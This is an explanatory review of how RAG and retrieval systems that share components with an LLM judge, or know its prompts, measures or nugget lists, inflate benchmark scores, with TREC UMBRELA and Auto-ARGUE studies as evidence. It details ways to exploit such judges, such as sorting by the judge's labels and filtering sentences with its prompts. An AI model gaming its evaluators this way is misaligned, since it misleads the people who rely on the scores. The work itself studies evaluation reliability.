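# Score inflation in LLM-judged benchmarks when systems know the judge's criteria or nugget list

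## How LLM judges score answers, and what a system can learn about them

A retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) system answers a request by searching a collection of documents and having a language model write an answer from the results, usually with citations. Researchers compare RAG systems on test collections, which are reusable sets of requests and documents with some record of what a good answer contains. People graded the answers for decades, but LLM judges increasingly do it. An LLM judge is a large language model that is given a prompt, a piece of the answer and a criterion, and returns a grade.

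LLM judges are fast and cheap, and they often rank systems much as humans do. They also use prompts, code and lists of required facts that a developer may see or accidentally reproduce. A system built with that knowledge can gain more in score than in quality. Score inflation is this excess, with quality judged by human assessors who do not know which system wrote the answer.

### One request, from search to score

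The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), run by the US standards institute NIST, sets yearly tasks called tracks on which research groups compare their systems. *Overview of the TREC 2024 NeuCLIR Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2025) describes one such task. A system receives a request in English and must return an English report whose substantive statements cite news stories in Chinese, Russian or Persian. One request, about the company Bayer and the lawsuits over its weedkiller Roundup, consists of a title, a problem statement and a note on the requester's background.

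In *Insider Knowledge*, Dietz, Li and colleagues (2026) followed this request through Crucible, a RAG system they built to probe its own evaluation. Crucible took the top 20 documents from a search over ten million, extracted passages, and assembled a report in which every sentence cites its source document. One sentence stated that Bayer had lost three Roundup cases in which the complainant alleged that the product contained glyphosate, a carcinogen.

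The judge was Llama-3.3-70B, whose weights anyone can download. One prompt had it check whether the cited document supports the sentence. Another had it check whether the sentence answers a question on the evaluator's list, such as "What do the RoundUp lawsuits allege?" The sentence does answer that question, so it earned credit for content. After the judge has checked the whole report, a script divides the number of listed questions the report answered by the total number on the list. The system's score on this measure is the mean of that fraction over all 19 requests in the collection.

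The questions on the list are nuggets. A nugget is one fact that a good answer should contain, written as a claim or as a question with its accepted answers. The evaluator scores answers using gold nuggets, which Crucible had not seen. Crucible wrote its sentence to answer its own question, "How many RoundUp cases has Bayer lost so far?" That question is a system nugget, meaning one that a system under test generates to write its answer. The sentence still satisfied the gold nugget because two lists of questions about the same lawsuits tend to overlap.

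### Where nuggets come from

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) traces the method to TREC's 2003 question-answering track, specifically its "definition questions", which no single phrase can answer. A NIST assessor read the relevant documents and listed facts, each narrow enough that the assessor could decide yes or no whether a response contained it. The assessor marked as vital the facts that any good response had to include, then checked every system's response against the list.

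A year later, in 2004, Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau proposed a similar approach for evaluating summaries, called the Pyramid method. Human-written summaries of the same documents differ a great deal, so a system's resemblance to any single one is partly luck. The Pyramid method therefore breaks several human summaries into content units and weights each unit by the number of summaries that express it. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (Mayfield, McNamee and colleagues, 2024) reprints an example about the Lockerbie bombing. All four summaries mention that two Libyans were accused, so that unit has weight 4. Three of them date the indictment to 1991, so the date has weight 3.

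Mayfield and colleagues trace today's nuggets to this second line of work, and conclude from it that a nugget records an assessor's opinion of what a report should contain. Another competent assessor would have written a somewhat different list. An excellent report can therefore miss gold nuggets, and a system that knows the list has an advantage that a reader of its reports might never notice.

Evaluators now make nuggets in three ways. One is by hand, as in the NeuCLIR report task, where assessors read the relevant documents in the original languages and wrote questions with sets of correct answers, without help from a language model. *CoverageBench* (2026) gives an average of about 15 nuggets per request. When Dietz and colleagues ran their experiments, they knew of no other public RAG benchmark with a fully manual nugget list.

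A cheaper method is to have a model draft the list and people edit it, as in AutoNuggetizer, the framework of Pradeep and colleagues for the TREC 2024 RAG track. GPT-4o goes through the documents relevant to a query and repeatedly updates a list of at most 30 nuggets, each 1 to 12 words long, in decreasing order of importance. Each nugget then gets the label "vital" or "okay". The relevance labels that determine which documents are used come either from NIST assessors or from UMBRELA, a prompt that has a language model grade documents. In the semi-manual condition, NIST assessors then edit the list.

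For a query about the part African rulers played in the triangular trade, Pradeep and colleagues print five sample nuggets from the model's draft and five from the edited list. One nugget, that the rulers' cooperation enabled large-scale slave trade, appears word for word in both samples, and another lost a few words. This is a small sample from one query, but it fits the worry that an edited list still reflects much of the model's own selection.

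The remaining way is to create nuggets without people. AutoNuggetizer can run without editors. *FreshStack* (2025), a retrieval benchmark for technical documents, used GPT-4o to extract nuggets from Stack Overflow questions and answers. In *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which covers RAG over video and other media, Qwen3 wrote a question for each reference claim. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) automatically generates both the question and the answer in each nugget, on the reasoning that a judge that depends on handmade nuggets is only partly automatic.

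That dependence has a purpose, though. Mayfield and colleagues wanted human-made evaluation data so that systems would compete on effectiveness rather than on their resemblance to machine output. Dietz argues in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that letting a model propose the nuggets significantly weakens this protection, because a person who sees the machine's suggestion before forming an opinion tends to go along with it. If a model wrote the list, a RAG system that runs a similar model with a similar prompt may well write nearly the same list.

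### Grading a report sentence by sentence

Mayfield and colleagues proposed ARGUE (Automated Report Generation Under Evaluation), a framework for grading long reports with citations. For each sentence, the grader works through a flowchart of eight yes/no questions.

If a sentence cites a document that does not support it, the report loses credit. If the document does support it, the sentence earns credit when it answers a nugget question and the document is one the assessor linked to that answer. A true, properly cited sentence that answers no nugget question neither earns nor loses credit, because someone else might have considered it a nugget.

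A report loses no credit for an uncited sentence that needs no citation, such as an introduction or a summary of earlier sentences. If an uncited sentence makes a claim that needs a source, the report loses credit the first time the claim appears. A statement that the collection lacks some piece of information earns credit only if the assessor had listed that gap as a nugget.

Mayfield and colleagues score an example by hand. A Hollywood reporter wants to know how *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* traded the title of highest-grossing film, and the assessor has written five nuggets. The machine's report has 16 sentences. Five earn credit, none is penalized, and the other eleven are excluded, so precision is 5/(16 − 11) = 1.0. Three of the five credited sentences answer the same nugget question, about a re-release in China, so the report covers only three of the five nuggets and recall is 0.6.

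So a report can have perfect precision even if more than two thirds of its sentences contribute nothing. Harmless filler doesn't lower the score under this scheme, though it uses up space. Mayfield and colleagues suggest a length limit, partly to discourage systems from adding sentences in the hope of a match. They also leave fluency, coherence and structure for others to measure, so a system could get worse at all three without losing points.

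*Auto-ARGUE* (Walden, Mason and colleagues, 2025) is a public Python implementation of the flowchart. A language model answers the questions that require judgment with YES or NO, guided by a few examples in the prompt, and the program looks up the other answers in the evaluation data. Some nuggets require all of their listed answers and others only one. The program pools answers across the report, so two required answers for the same nugget can appear in different sentences. The two main measures are sentence precision, the proportion of sentences supported by all of their citations, and nugget recall. A weighted version of recall counts a vital nugget as 1 and an okay nugget as 0.5.

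### Four measures and a worked example

Dietz and colleagues compute the four measures in their Crucible experiments from Auto-ARGUE's yes/no answers. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), which presents Crucible as a system, also reports Auto-ARGUE measures. For example, a system might write an 8-sentence report for a request with 12 gold nuggets. The report covers 6 of the nuggets, 5 of its sentences contain a nugget, and the cited documents support 6 of its 8 citations.

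| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget recall | covered nuggets / gold nuggets | 6/12 = 0.50 |
| Nugget density | covered nuggets / sentences | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Relevant sentences | sentences with nuggets / all sentences | 5/8 = 0.625 |
| Citation support | supported citations / citations | 6/8 = 0.75 |

Recall rewards an answer for covering more nuggets, and density rewards it for covering them in fewer sentences. Density can exceed 1 because a sentence can contain several nuggets. Here, five sentences cover six nuggets, so at least one sentence must contain two or more.

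Editing can raise the scores for reasons that have little to do with knowledge of the topic. Suppose a system deletes one of the three sentences that contain no nugget, and that sentence carried one of the two unsupported citations. Recall stays at 0.50, but density rises to 6/7 (0.86), relevant sentences to 5/7 (0.71), and citation support to 6/7 (0.86). Three of the four measures improve, though the report contains nothing new. The reader may be better off without a badly sourced sentence or may miss the context it gave, but the scores are the same either way.

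A citation support score also depends on whether it is averaged over citations or over sentences. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) gives full support a weight of 1, partial support 0.5 and no support 0, and computes both averages. In its example, one sentence has partial support, one has full support, and one cites nothing. The score is 1.5/2 = 0.75 averaged over citations and 1.5/3 = 0.50 averaged over sentences. The measure in the table averages over citations, so an uncited sentence doesn't affect it.

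### Why researchers trust a judge

The usual argument for an LLM judge is that it ranks systems in the same order as people do. Kendall's tau measures this agreement. It is the number of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for an identical one.

If people rank five systems A, B, C, D, E and the judge swaps C and D, the two rankings agree on nine of the ten pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8. Without ties, the share of pairs in opposite order is (1 − tau)/2, which is 10% for a tau of 0.8 and 30% for a tau of 0.4.

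Walden and colleagues made this check on 51 runs from the NeuCLIR task, 17 for each language, where a run is one system's submitted set of reports. They found good agreement between Auto-ARGUE's rankings and those of the human assessors, especially on sentence precision. Pradeep and colleagues found strong agreement at the level of runs for the fully automatic AutoNuggetizer, and stronger agreement when they automated only the matching of nuggets to answers. Agreement on single queries still needed to improve. *Auto-Judge* (Farzi, Hagen and colleagues, 2026), whose benchmark compares LLM judges with one another, also reports correlations, a common measure in the field.

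*Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026), which covers the successor to the NeuCLIR task, reports a weaker correlation between Auto-ARGUE and human annotation, using a variant of the coefficient called tau-GAP. Assessors made the nuggets for that track, so machine-made nuggets cannot explain the weaker correlation.

Even when tau is high, a judge can also inflate scores and change which run comes first, as the TREC 2025 RAG track shows. Upadhyay and colleagues publish two sets of scores for 20 runs. Both use the same human-edited nuggets and count the vital nuggets that an answer fully supports. NIST assessors matched nuggets to answers for one set, and GPT-4.1 did so for the other. GPT-4.1 gave all 20 runs a higher score. The run that ranked second under the assessors' matching went from 0.37 to 0.50 and overtook the first-ranked run, which went from 0.39 to 0.48. Of the three automated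 settings that Upadhyay and colleagues compared with the fully manual one, this one still had the highest rank correlation on that measure.

Tau depends only on the order of the systems, so a judge can score every system too high and still have a perfect tau. That may be acceptable for a leaderboard, but a high tau is weak support for a claim that a change improved a system by a certain number of points, which is the kind of claim that inflation affects.

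*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) adds two objections. The first is that agreement on rankings can hide disagreement on individual labels. The paper cites work on dialogue systems in which the rank correlation between systems was perfect while agreement on single labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61. The second, which seems more damaging, is that researchers compute these correlations on the systems that existed when the test collection was made.

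(Correction: the last sentence above should begin "Their other objection is the more damaging one".)

Future systems will use language models more, and some will include parts of a judge. A high tau on older systems is not evidence that a judge will rank these newer systems accurately.

### What a developer can know

Judge criteria are everything that determines the judge's score: the measures, the prompt, the judge model, any rubric, and the gold nuggets. Evaluation access is what a system or its developers know about these criteria, whether through publication, a leak or a guess. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz et al.) distinguishes three levels of access, and the report with 12 gold nuggets shows how useful each level is.

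The mildest level is knowing the measures, which almost everyone does because organisers publish how they score. A developer who knows that nugget recall and citation support decide the ranking will aim for dense, cited sentences and put little effort into transitions. Crucible's system nuggets are deliberately modelled on the question-and-answer form that ARGUE uses.

A developer who knows the prompt and the judge model can run the judge themselves. Auto-ARGUE's code and choice of model are public, and Pradeep and colleagues published AutoNuggetizer's drafting prompt. In the worked example, two of the eight citations fail the support check. A system that runs the same check on its draft can find and drop both, raising citation support from 6/8 = 0.75 to 6/6 = 1.0.

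A system that knows the gold nuggets can look for a document that answers each of the 12 questions, write a cited sentence for each, and reach a recall of 1.0. Mayfield and colleagues rule this out by requiring that the report writer know nothing about the nuggets. But a system can still guess a nugget. Crucible, without any tuning towards the gold list, generated the question of how much the court ordered Bayer to pay Dewayne Johnson, which was a gold nugget.

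### Circularity, with or without intent

An evaluation is circular when the same procedure, or a closely similar one, both shapes a system's output and scores it. Dietz and colleagues illustrate this in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* with BM25, a classic formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If an evaluator declared BM25's top ten documents to be the relevant ones, a search engine running BM25 would score perfectly on its first ten results, but nobody would accept that as evidence of a good search engine. Circularity is harder to spot with an LLM judge because the judge's answers look like opinions about quality.

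Circularity describes how a system and its evaluation are connected, while score inflation is a quantity that can be zero even when the evaluation is circular. A system that checks its citations with the judge's prompt may really cite better, which benefits its readers. But with a circular evaluation, we can't tell from the judge's score alone how much of the gain is real. That requires a comparison with human grades, which a later section puts into a formula. The wider pattern, in which a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it, is called Goodhart's law.

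None of this requires cheating, because a developer can unknowingly gain evaluation access through training data, a similar prompt, a shared heuristic or the same underlying model, as Dietz and colleagues point out in both papers. Crucible and its judge both ran on Llama-3.3-70B, a natural choice for anyone who wants a capable open model.

The results of the TREC 2025 RAG track suggest that it has become common for systems to share components with their judge. GPT-4.1 merged the track's draft nuggets and matched them to answers. Some submitted runs are called "gpt41", "nuggetizer", "nugget-generation" and "IDACCS-nugg-gpt-4-1". Names are weak evidence of how a system works, but several groups appear to have independently built their systems from the same parts as the evaluation.

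## Ranking documents with the judge's own labels at TREC 2024

The TREC 2024 RAG track also scored the search step separately. Each run returned a ranked list of 100 passages for each of 301 queries, and the LLM judge UMBRELA graded passages from those lists. One research group had sorted its lists with an LLM judge before submitting them. Its runs and a later simulation provide early measurements of how this circularity affects a leaderboard.

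### UMBRELA and the claim that it can replace assessors

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) is an open-source reconstruction of a grading method from Microsoft's search engine Bing. GPT-4o receives a query and a passage and returns a grade from 0 to 3. A passage gets a 0 if it is unrelated to the query, a 1 if it is related but contains no answer, a 2 if it contains some answer, which may be unclear or buried, and a 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The public prompt includes instructions to consider what the searcher probably wanted, how well the passage matches that and how trustworthy it is, then to give a number without explaining it.

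To test UMBRELA, Upadhyay and colleagues used it to regrade passages that human assessors had graded for five earlier TREC tracks. Its labels for single passages often differed from the assessors' labels. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was between 0.42 and 0.50 even when passages were labeled only as relevant or not. The two sets of labels still produced nearly the same ranking of systems, with tau between 0.87 and 0.94.

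A judge can reach a tau that high even when its labels are poor. In *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, Farzi and Dietz (2025) gave the same prompt to FLAN-T5-large, which has fewer than a billion parameters. On data from the 2023 track, its kappa on the four-grade scale was 0.06, barely above chance, compared with 0.31 for GPT-4o. Its tau was still 0.87, close to GPT-4o's 0.91. Presumably the small model's mistakes average out over many queries.

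All scores in this section are normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG). NDCG divides each passage's grade by log2(position + 1), so that passages further down the list count for less, and adds up the results. It then divides that total by the highest total any ordering could reach, so a perfect ordering scores 1.

The organisers of the 2024 track compared four ways of grading the runs. UMBRELA did all the grading in one, and NIST assessors did all of it in another. In the two hybrids, UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0 and assessors judged the rest. According to NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track*, some assessors could see UMBRELA's grade while they worked.

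In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) report a tau of 0.89 between UMBRELA's ranking of 75 runs and the fully manual one. They dispute the organisers' conclusions that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for measuring how effective a run is, and that involving people brought no obvious benefit.

There is a decent case for that conclusion. Soboroff (2024) writes in *Don’t Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that six contractors take two to four weeks to make the relevance judgments for a typical TREC track. Clarke and Dietz acknowledge that GPT-4o could not have memorised the answers, because the collection and queries were new. Human labels also contain mistakes. Upadhyay and colleagues found that, for a query about the daily life of Thai people, an assessor had given the top grade to a passage about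 the stripes on the Thai flag. UMBRELA gave the passage a 0, which seems more accurate.

Clarke and Dietz first object to the set of systems used to compute the tau of 0.89. Some runs were so weak that any judge could put them at the bottom, and these easy comparisons raise tau. Without the worst 15 runs, tau is about 0.84. Among the 20 runs that the assessors scored highest, it is 0.51, which means UMBRELA and the assessors disagree on the order of about a quarter of the pairs. The assessors ranked UMBRELA's top run fifth, and UMBRELA ranked the assessors' top run sixth. The order of the top runs matters because researchers who publish a new method usually want to show that it beats the best existing ones.

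But the 0.51 is itself uncertain. Assessors judged only 27 of the 301 queries, and Clarke and Dietz point out that the comparison came without error bars. Any two measurements will disagree more about systems that are close together. A second panel of assessors might also have reordered the top 20, but Clarke and Dietz have none to compare with. Their objection has still changed practice to some extent. *DoGMaTiQ*, for example, includes correlations inflated by weak systems among the risks to assess in its own automated evaluation.

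### Two runs from Waterloo

Clarke's own group, at the University of Waterloo, was the one that sorted its lists with an LLM judge. *Monster Ranking*, by Clarke, Huo and Arabzadeh, describes how they made the run, called uwc1. GPT-4o wrote a short answer to each query, and the group searched with the query alone and again with the answer added. A mix of older and newer search methods produced 15 preliminary rankings.

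The group pooled the top 20 passages from each of the 15 rankings and had GPT-4o grade the pool on a four-point scale. GPT-4o then compared the top-graded passages in pairs, with each pair presented in both orders. If the two results conflicted, the longer passage won. The group sorted the final list by the results of the paired comparisons, then by grade, and used a fusion of the 15 rankings to break any remaining ties.

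Under UMBRELA, uwc1 came 5th. Under the human assessors it came 28th.

The group took its grading prompt from a 2023 paper by Guglielmo Faggioli and colleagues, including Clarke and Dietz, not from UMBRELA. Both prompts were public. UMBRELA and uwc1 shared only the model, GPT-4o, and the task of grading passages for relevance, so hiding UMBRELA's exact wording would not have prevented this result. Other groups could have used the method too, since each query took 12 minutes and cost a dollar, or about $300 for all 301.

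Clarke and Dietz write that the team deliberately designed uwc1 to subvert the automatic evaluation. That would make it a subversion probe, a system modified on purpose to exploit what its developers know about an evaluation, in order to test it. *Monster Ranking* instead describes the aim as finding the best possible ranking at any cost, as a yardstick for cheaper systems. Its only hint of a problem is a remark that the runs may look better under LLM evaluation because they contain an LLM evaluation step. The second account is more worrying if accurate, because it would mean that a group that simply wanted a good ranking ended up with a misleading score.

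UMBRELA ranked uwc1 much higher than people did, but the two ranks don't give the size of the inflation. To measure it, we would need both UMBRELA's and the assessors' scores for uwc1 without the LLM's grades. The group submitted such a run, the plain fusion of the 15 rankings, but Clarke and Dietz don't report its human score, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o's sorting made uwc1 better or worse for readers.

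A second run, uwc2, does have a baseline. The group took the track's official baseline run, had an LLM grade the top 25 passages with another published prompt, and sorted them by grade. This raised the run from 9th place to 4th under the human assessors' labels and from 7th to 3rd under UMBRELA's. The gain in rank was at least as large with the human labels, so by that measure there is no sign of inflation, and sorting with an LLM judge seems to have improved the list.

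UMBRELA ranked the two runs 3rd and 5th, but the assessors ranked them 24 places apart, and only one kept its high rank. The rule that settled contradictory comparisons in favor of the longer passage may partly explain the gap. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Yu, Li and Zuccon, 2026) found that LLM relevance grades can be highly sensitive to passage length and surface wording, and that models often give high grades, with high confidence, to passages that don't meet the searcher's need. This explanation is still a guess, because the runs also differ in their starting passages and in the paired comparisons, and nobody has tested these differences one at a time.

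### Sorting every run by UMBRELA's grades

Soboroff, whom Clarke and Dietz quote, explains why this problem is hard to engineer away: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." A program that can decide whether a passage is relevant can also rank passages by putting the ones it considers relevant first. An LLM judge is therefore a ranking method whose output the evaluator has chosen to treat as correct.

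A system that sorts its passages with the judge will therefore get the best score those passages allow. A system that judges relevance more accurately than the judge will lose points wherever they disagree, so the judge sets a ceiling on measured performance. Human labels would also produce perfect scores if a system had them in advance, but systems don't have them, whereas anyone can generate UMBRELA's labels by running it.

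Sorting passages by the judge's grades can improve a ranking and also inflate its score. Suppose a run lists three passages in the order C, A, B. UMBRELA grades A, B and C as 3, 2 and 0, and an assessor grades them 1, 3 and 0. The run's NDCG is 0.68 by UMBRELA's grades and 0.59 by the assessor's. Sorting by UMBRELA's grades gives the order A, B, C. This raises the NDCG to 1.00 by UMBRELA's grades, because the same grades set the order and the score, and to 0.80 by the assessor's. The list is better for the reader, since C, which both graded 0, is now last. But UMBRELA's score rose by 0.32 and the assessor's by 0.21, so about a third of the gain in UMBRELA's score is inflation.

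Clarke and Dietz sorted the passages in every run in the track by their official UMBRELA grades, kept the original order for ties, and scored the new runs with both sets of labels. Dietz and colleagues repeat the analysis in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* and note that such a run would count as an ordinary automatic submission under TREC's standards.

The sorted runs were better. Human-judged NDCG rose consistently across the systems, which fits what happened to uwc2. At the same time, UMBRELA became a worse guide to which system was best:

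| Runs compared | Tau as submitted | Tau after sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not given | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not given | −0.40 |

In the top 60, the share of pairs in opposite order rose from about 8% to 18%. In the top 5, UMBRELA's order differed from the assessors' on seven of the ten pairs.

The scores also differed between the two sets of labels. Twelve of the sorted systems had an NDCG above 0.95 under UMBRELA's labels, which would suggest almost no room for improvement. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under the assessors' labels.

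### How much the simulation proves

The most striking number in the table, −0.40, is probably also the weakest evidence. It depends on ten pairs, and with labels for only 27 queries, the assessors' ranking of the best systems is uncertain. The twelve systems above 0.95 lie within 0.04 of one another by human labels, so a few different judgments could easily change their order.

The rows with a "before" figure are more informative. They show that sorting lowered tau by 0.21 in the top 60 but by only 0.07 in both the top 20 and the top 15. UMBRELA and the assessors already disagreed about the best runs before sorting, so circularity can't explain most of the disagreement there. The larger change involves systems further down, which the judge could tell apart before sorting but not after.

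Even that drop may have more than one cause. Sorting every run with the same grades makes the runs more alike, and similar runs are harder to rank with any measure. A useful control would sort with UMBRELA and score with a second, unrelated judge that had agreed equally well with people beforehand. The drop in tau with the second judge would show the effect of similarity, and any further drop with UMBRELA would be a fair estimate of what circularity adds. Clarke and Dietz report no such control.

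The gap between 0.95 and about 0.70 is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the order of close competitors. Only part of the gap comes from sorting, however, because LLM judges tend to be lenient, and UMBRELA gave some runs generous scores before anyone re-ranked them. UMBRELA scored one submitted run at 0.81 and the assessors scored it at 0.63, though that run also contained an LLM evaluator. To isolate the effect of sorting, we'd need both scores for the twelve systems before and after sorting. Clarke and Dietz plot the systems but don't print those numbers.

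The simulation is also limited because it used the same labels that UMBRELA had produced for the track. A participant in 2024 would have had to run the tool themselves, and small differences between runs of GPT-4o would have made their labels match less exactly. The simulation is therefore an extreme case of access to the evaluation, and uwc1 is a rough example of what happens with less access.

Anyone who reuses the collection today can download the judge's labels and rank documents with them. TREC RAG's *TREC 2024 RAG UMBRELA Qrels Released* provides the labels for all 301 queries, along with the command for computing the scores. Publishing them is normal and useful, since other researchers need them to compare new systems with old ones. But because the labels are public, a high UMBRELA score on this collection is weak evidence that a system is good unless the researcher also explains how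 the system ranks its passages.

### Judges and rankers built on different models

UMBRELA and uwc1 both ran on GPT-4o, so the shared model may explain the effect. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) looked for it more widely in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*. They had seven LLM-based rankers reorder the top 100 passages that BM25 retrieved for each of 97 queries from TREC's 2019 and 2020 Deep Learning tracks. Six of the seven used models from the T5 family or its relative UL2. The judges were versions of Google's Gemini running the UMBRELA software's implementation of the Bing method.

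For comparison, Balog and colleagues built "oracle" rankings from the human labels. In one, the passages were in the best possible order according to those labels. In five others, that order was degraded by a known amount, for example by swapping the best result with the worst. The researchers therefore knew the true order of these rankings, which were made without an LLM.

On the 2019 queries, the perfect oracle scored 0.892 by human labels and the best LLM-based ranker scored 0.747. Gemini 1.5 Pro reversed their order, giving the oracle 0.864 and the ranker 0.947. In both 2019 and 2020, it scored all seven LLM-based rankers above the perfect oracle. It ordered the six oracles reasonably well, with a tau against the human ranking of 0.60 for 2019 and 0.87 for 2020. Across all 14 systems, including the LLM-based rankers, tau fell to 0.08 and 0.14, which is close to no agreement.

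Balog and colleagues call this a bias towards LLM-based rankers. But the oracles were built and scored with the same human labels. If an assessor wrongly gave a 3 to a passage about a flag, the perfect oracle puts that passage near the top and gets full credit for it. A judge that marks the oracle down for this is correct. The experiment shows that LLM rankers and LLM judges agree with each other more than with the assessors, but it can't show who is right about the disputed passages. New assessors could settle that by grading those passages without seeing the old labels.

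The result for the seventh ranker, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, is harder to explain by bad labels. On the 2020 queries it came third of the seven by human labels, but first by the labels of all three larger Gemini judges. By Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels it was also significantly better than a ranker built on FLAN-UL2, while the human labels showed no significant difference. A ranker from the judge's own family may therefore have an extra advantage, although this is one ranker on 54 queries.

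At least in this setup, the rankers gained from putting passages in an order that matched the judge's ratings. The advantage doesn't seem to come from a bias toward machine-written text. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages and scored the perfect oracle again with Gemini 1.5 Pro. The oracle's NDCG on the 2019 queries was 0.868 with the rewritten passages and 0.883 with the originals, a difference that wasn't significant.

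In *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026) tested Soboroff's argument from the other direction, by using rankers as judges. They took eight existing re-rankers, with between 220 million and 32 billion parameters, and converted their outputs into labels of relevant or not relevant. In about 40% to 50% of cases, the re-rankers judged as well as UMBRELA or better. On the 2022 Deep Learning track, one of them reached a tau of 0.937 with the assessors' ranking, against 0.905 for UMBRELA. These results make it hard to argue that ranking and judging are different in kind.

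Each judge then scored BM25 and all eight re-rankers. It ranked its own re-ranker first, re-rankers from the same model family next, and the others after that. First place is almost guaranteed, because if a judge calls every passage above some score relevant, a re-ranker that sorts by the same score puts all of those passages ahead of the rest. The preference for the same family is more informative, because no such guarantee applies to a larger or smaller model from that family. It suggests that a developer can benefit from circularity without using the judge itself, as long as the system contains a similar model.

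### Where the dispute stands

Clarke and Dietz disagree with the organisers about the data less than their paper's title suggests. The organisers measured a tau of 0.89 on runs as people submitted them in 2024, when few contained an LLM evaluator. Clarke and Dietz measured 0.63 in the top 60 with an LLM evaluator in every run. Both figures can be right, and which one is the better guide to a given leaderboard depends on which set of runs it resembles. Sorting by UMBRELA's grades helps readers, so good developers will want to do it, and leaderboards will probably come to resemble the second set.

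In *Monster Ranking*, Clarke's group proposed a use for an LLM judge that remains reasonable. The process behind uwc1 is too slow and expensive for a working search engine, but its output could help evaluate cheaper rankers. This should work as long as those rankers contain nothing similar to the judge. A small ranker trained on the judge's labels would cost much less per query but would bring the circularity back.

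Later work has moved towards checking labels as well as rankings. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compares GPT-4o with human assessors on whether a cited document supports a sentence, and reports that they chose exactly the same label 56% of the time. These labels concern citations, so the result doesn't answer Clarke and Dietz on relevance.

The dispute is not fully settled, but some researchers have contributed to both sides. Soboroff, who argued against LLM relevance judgments, also co-authored the organisers' study. Nick Craswell of Microsoft, another co-author of that study, later joined Clarke and Dietz on *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. In that paper, Dietz and colleagues accept that UMBRELA ranks the original systems much as people do, and they encourage developers to use it for re-ranking, provided nobody then uses UMBRELA to evaluate the result.

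## Filtering sentences with the judge's own prompts

A report generator has more ways to suit a judge than a system that only sorts existing passages by UMBRELA's grades, because it writes new text and can choose which questions to answer, which sentences to keep and which documents to cite. Dietz and colleagues built Crucible to measure how much such choices raise Auto-ARGUE scores. They first compared it with report generators designed for other evaluations. Then they had Crucible test its own sentences with Auto-ARGUE's prompts before assembling a report.

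### How Crucible writes a report

The first of Crucible's four steps creates its system nuggets. For each document from an initial search, Llama-3.3-70B writes a short summary tailored to the request and turns it into question-and-answer pairs. Several documents about the same lawsuits will prompt the same questions, so Crucible merges paraphrases, ranks the remaining questions and keeps the top 20. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* explains that the ranking combines the number of paraphrases each question had with the output of a classifier. Even the simplest version of Crucible uses this classifier. The classifier's 19 features include how well the question fits the requester's background, and many of them come from LLM judge prompts.

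The next step is retrieval. Crucible takes the top 20 documents from PLAID-X, a multilingual search model that the NeuCLIR organisers provided.

To extract sentences, Crucible then cuts the documents into chunks of about 1,000 characters. For every nugget and every chunk, it prompts the model to find a passage that supports the answer and condense it into one self-contained sentence. It also records the model's confidence. With 20 nuggets and 20 documents, this takes at least 400 model calls per report.

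Finally, Crucible selects the most confident sentences for each nugget, removes repeats, and joins the rest in the order of the nugget ranking, without smoothing the transitions between them. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets* argues that this doesn't hurt readability because each sentence stands on its own. ARGUE has no measure that could test this.

Dietz and colleagues ran Crucible on the 19 NeuCLIR requests, with 10 to 20 gold nuggets each and Llama-3.3-70B as both writer and judge. Short reports had up to one sentence per system nugget and 2,000 characters, medium reports had up to five sentences per nugget and 10,000 characters, and long reports had up to 20 sentences per nugget and a million characters, which allowed up to 400 sentences per report. Auto-ARGUE produced every score in these experiments, so the results can show how far a score moves but not whether a human assessor would agree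 with the change.

Because of a bug, the extraction prompts ran without their system message. That message tells the model what to do, so without it the model had to work from the names and descriptions of the fields it was filling in. Dietz and colleagues refer readers to an online appendix for updated results; the figures here are those printed in the paper. The bug may have made the filters look more useful, because a model without instructions probably writes more bad sentences for a filter to catch.

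### A rival built for another evaluation

To test whether knowing the measures helps, Dietz and colleagues compared Crucible with GINGER, a system by Weronika Lajewska and Krisztian Balog. GINGER also builds its answers from nuggets, but its nuggets are stretches of text copied from retrieved passages. It groups them by topic, ranks the topics, summarises the best ones and rewrites the summaries for fluency. Lajewska and Balog designed it for the TREC 2024 RAG track and its AutoNuggetizer scoring, so they presumably didn't use knowledge of ARGUE. Crucible beat GINGER by 16% to 100%, depending on the measure.

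We can't tell how much of that large advantage comes from knowing the measures, because the two systems differ in almost everything else. The clearest example is citations. The released version of GINGER doesn't produce any, so Dietz and colleagues added them by citing, for each summary, the document whose nuggets were closest to the centre of the topic group. *Incorporating Q&A Nuggets into Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports citation support of 0.44 for GINGER and 0.90 for Crucible, but part of that gap is due to the improvised citations rather than GINGER itself.

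Crucible scored 0.429 on nugget recall, while GINGER scored 0.244 with GPT-4o and 0.241 with Llama, so the choice of language model doesn't explain the gap. The method might, because a system that writes a sentence for each of 20 separate questions should cover a topic more systematically than one that summarises clusters of text.

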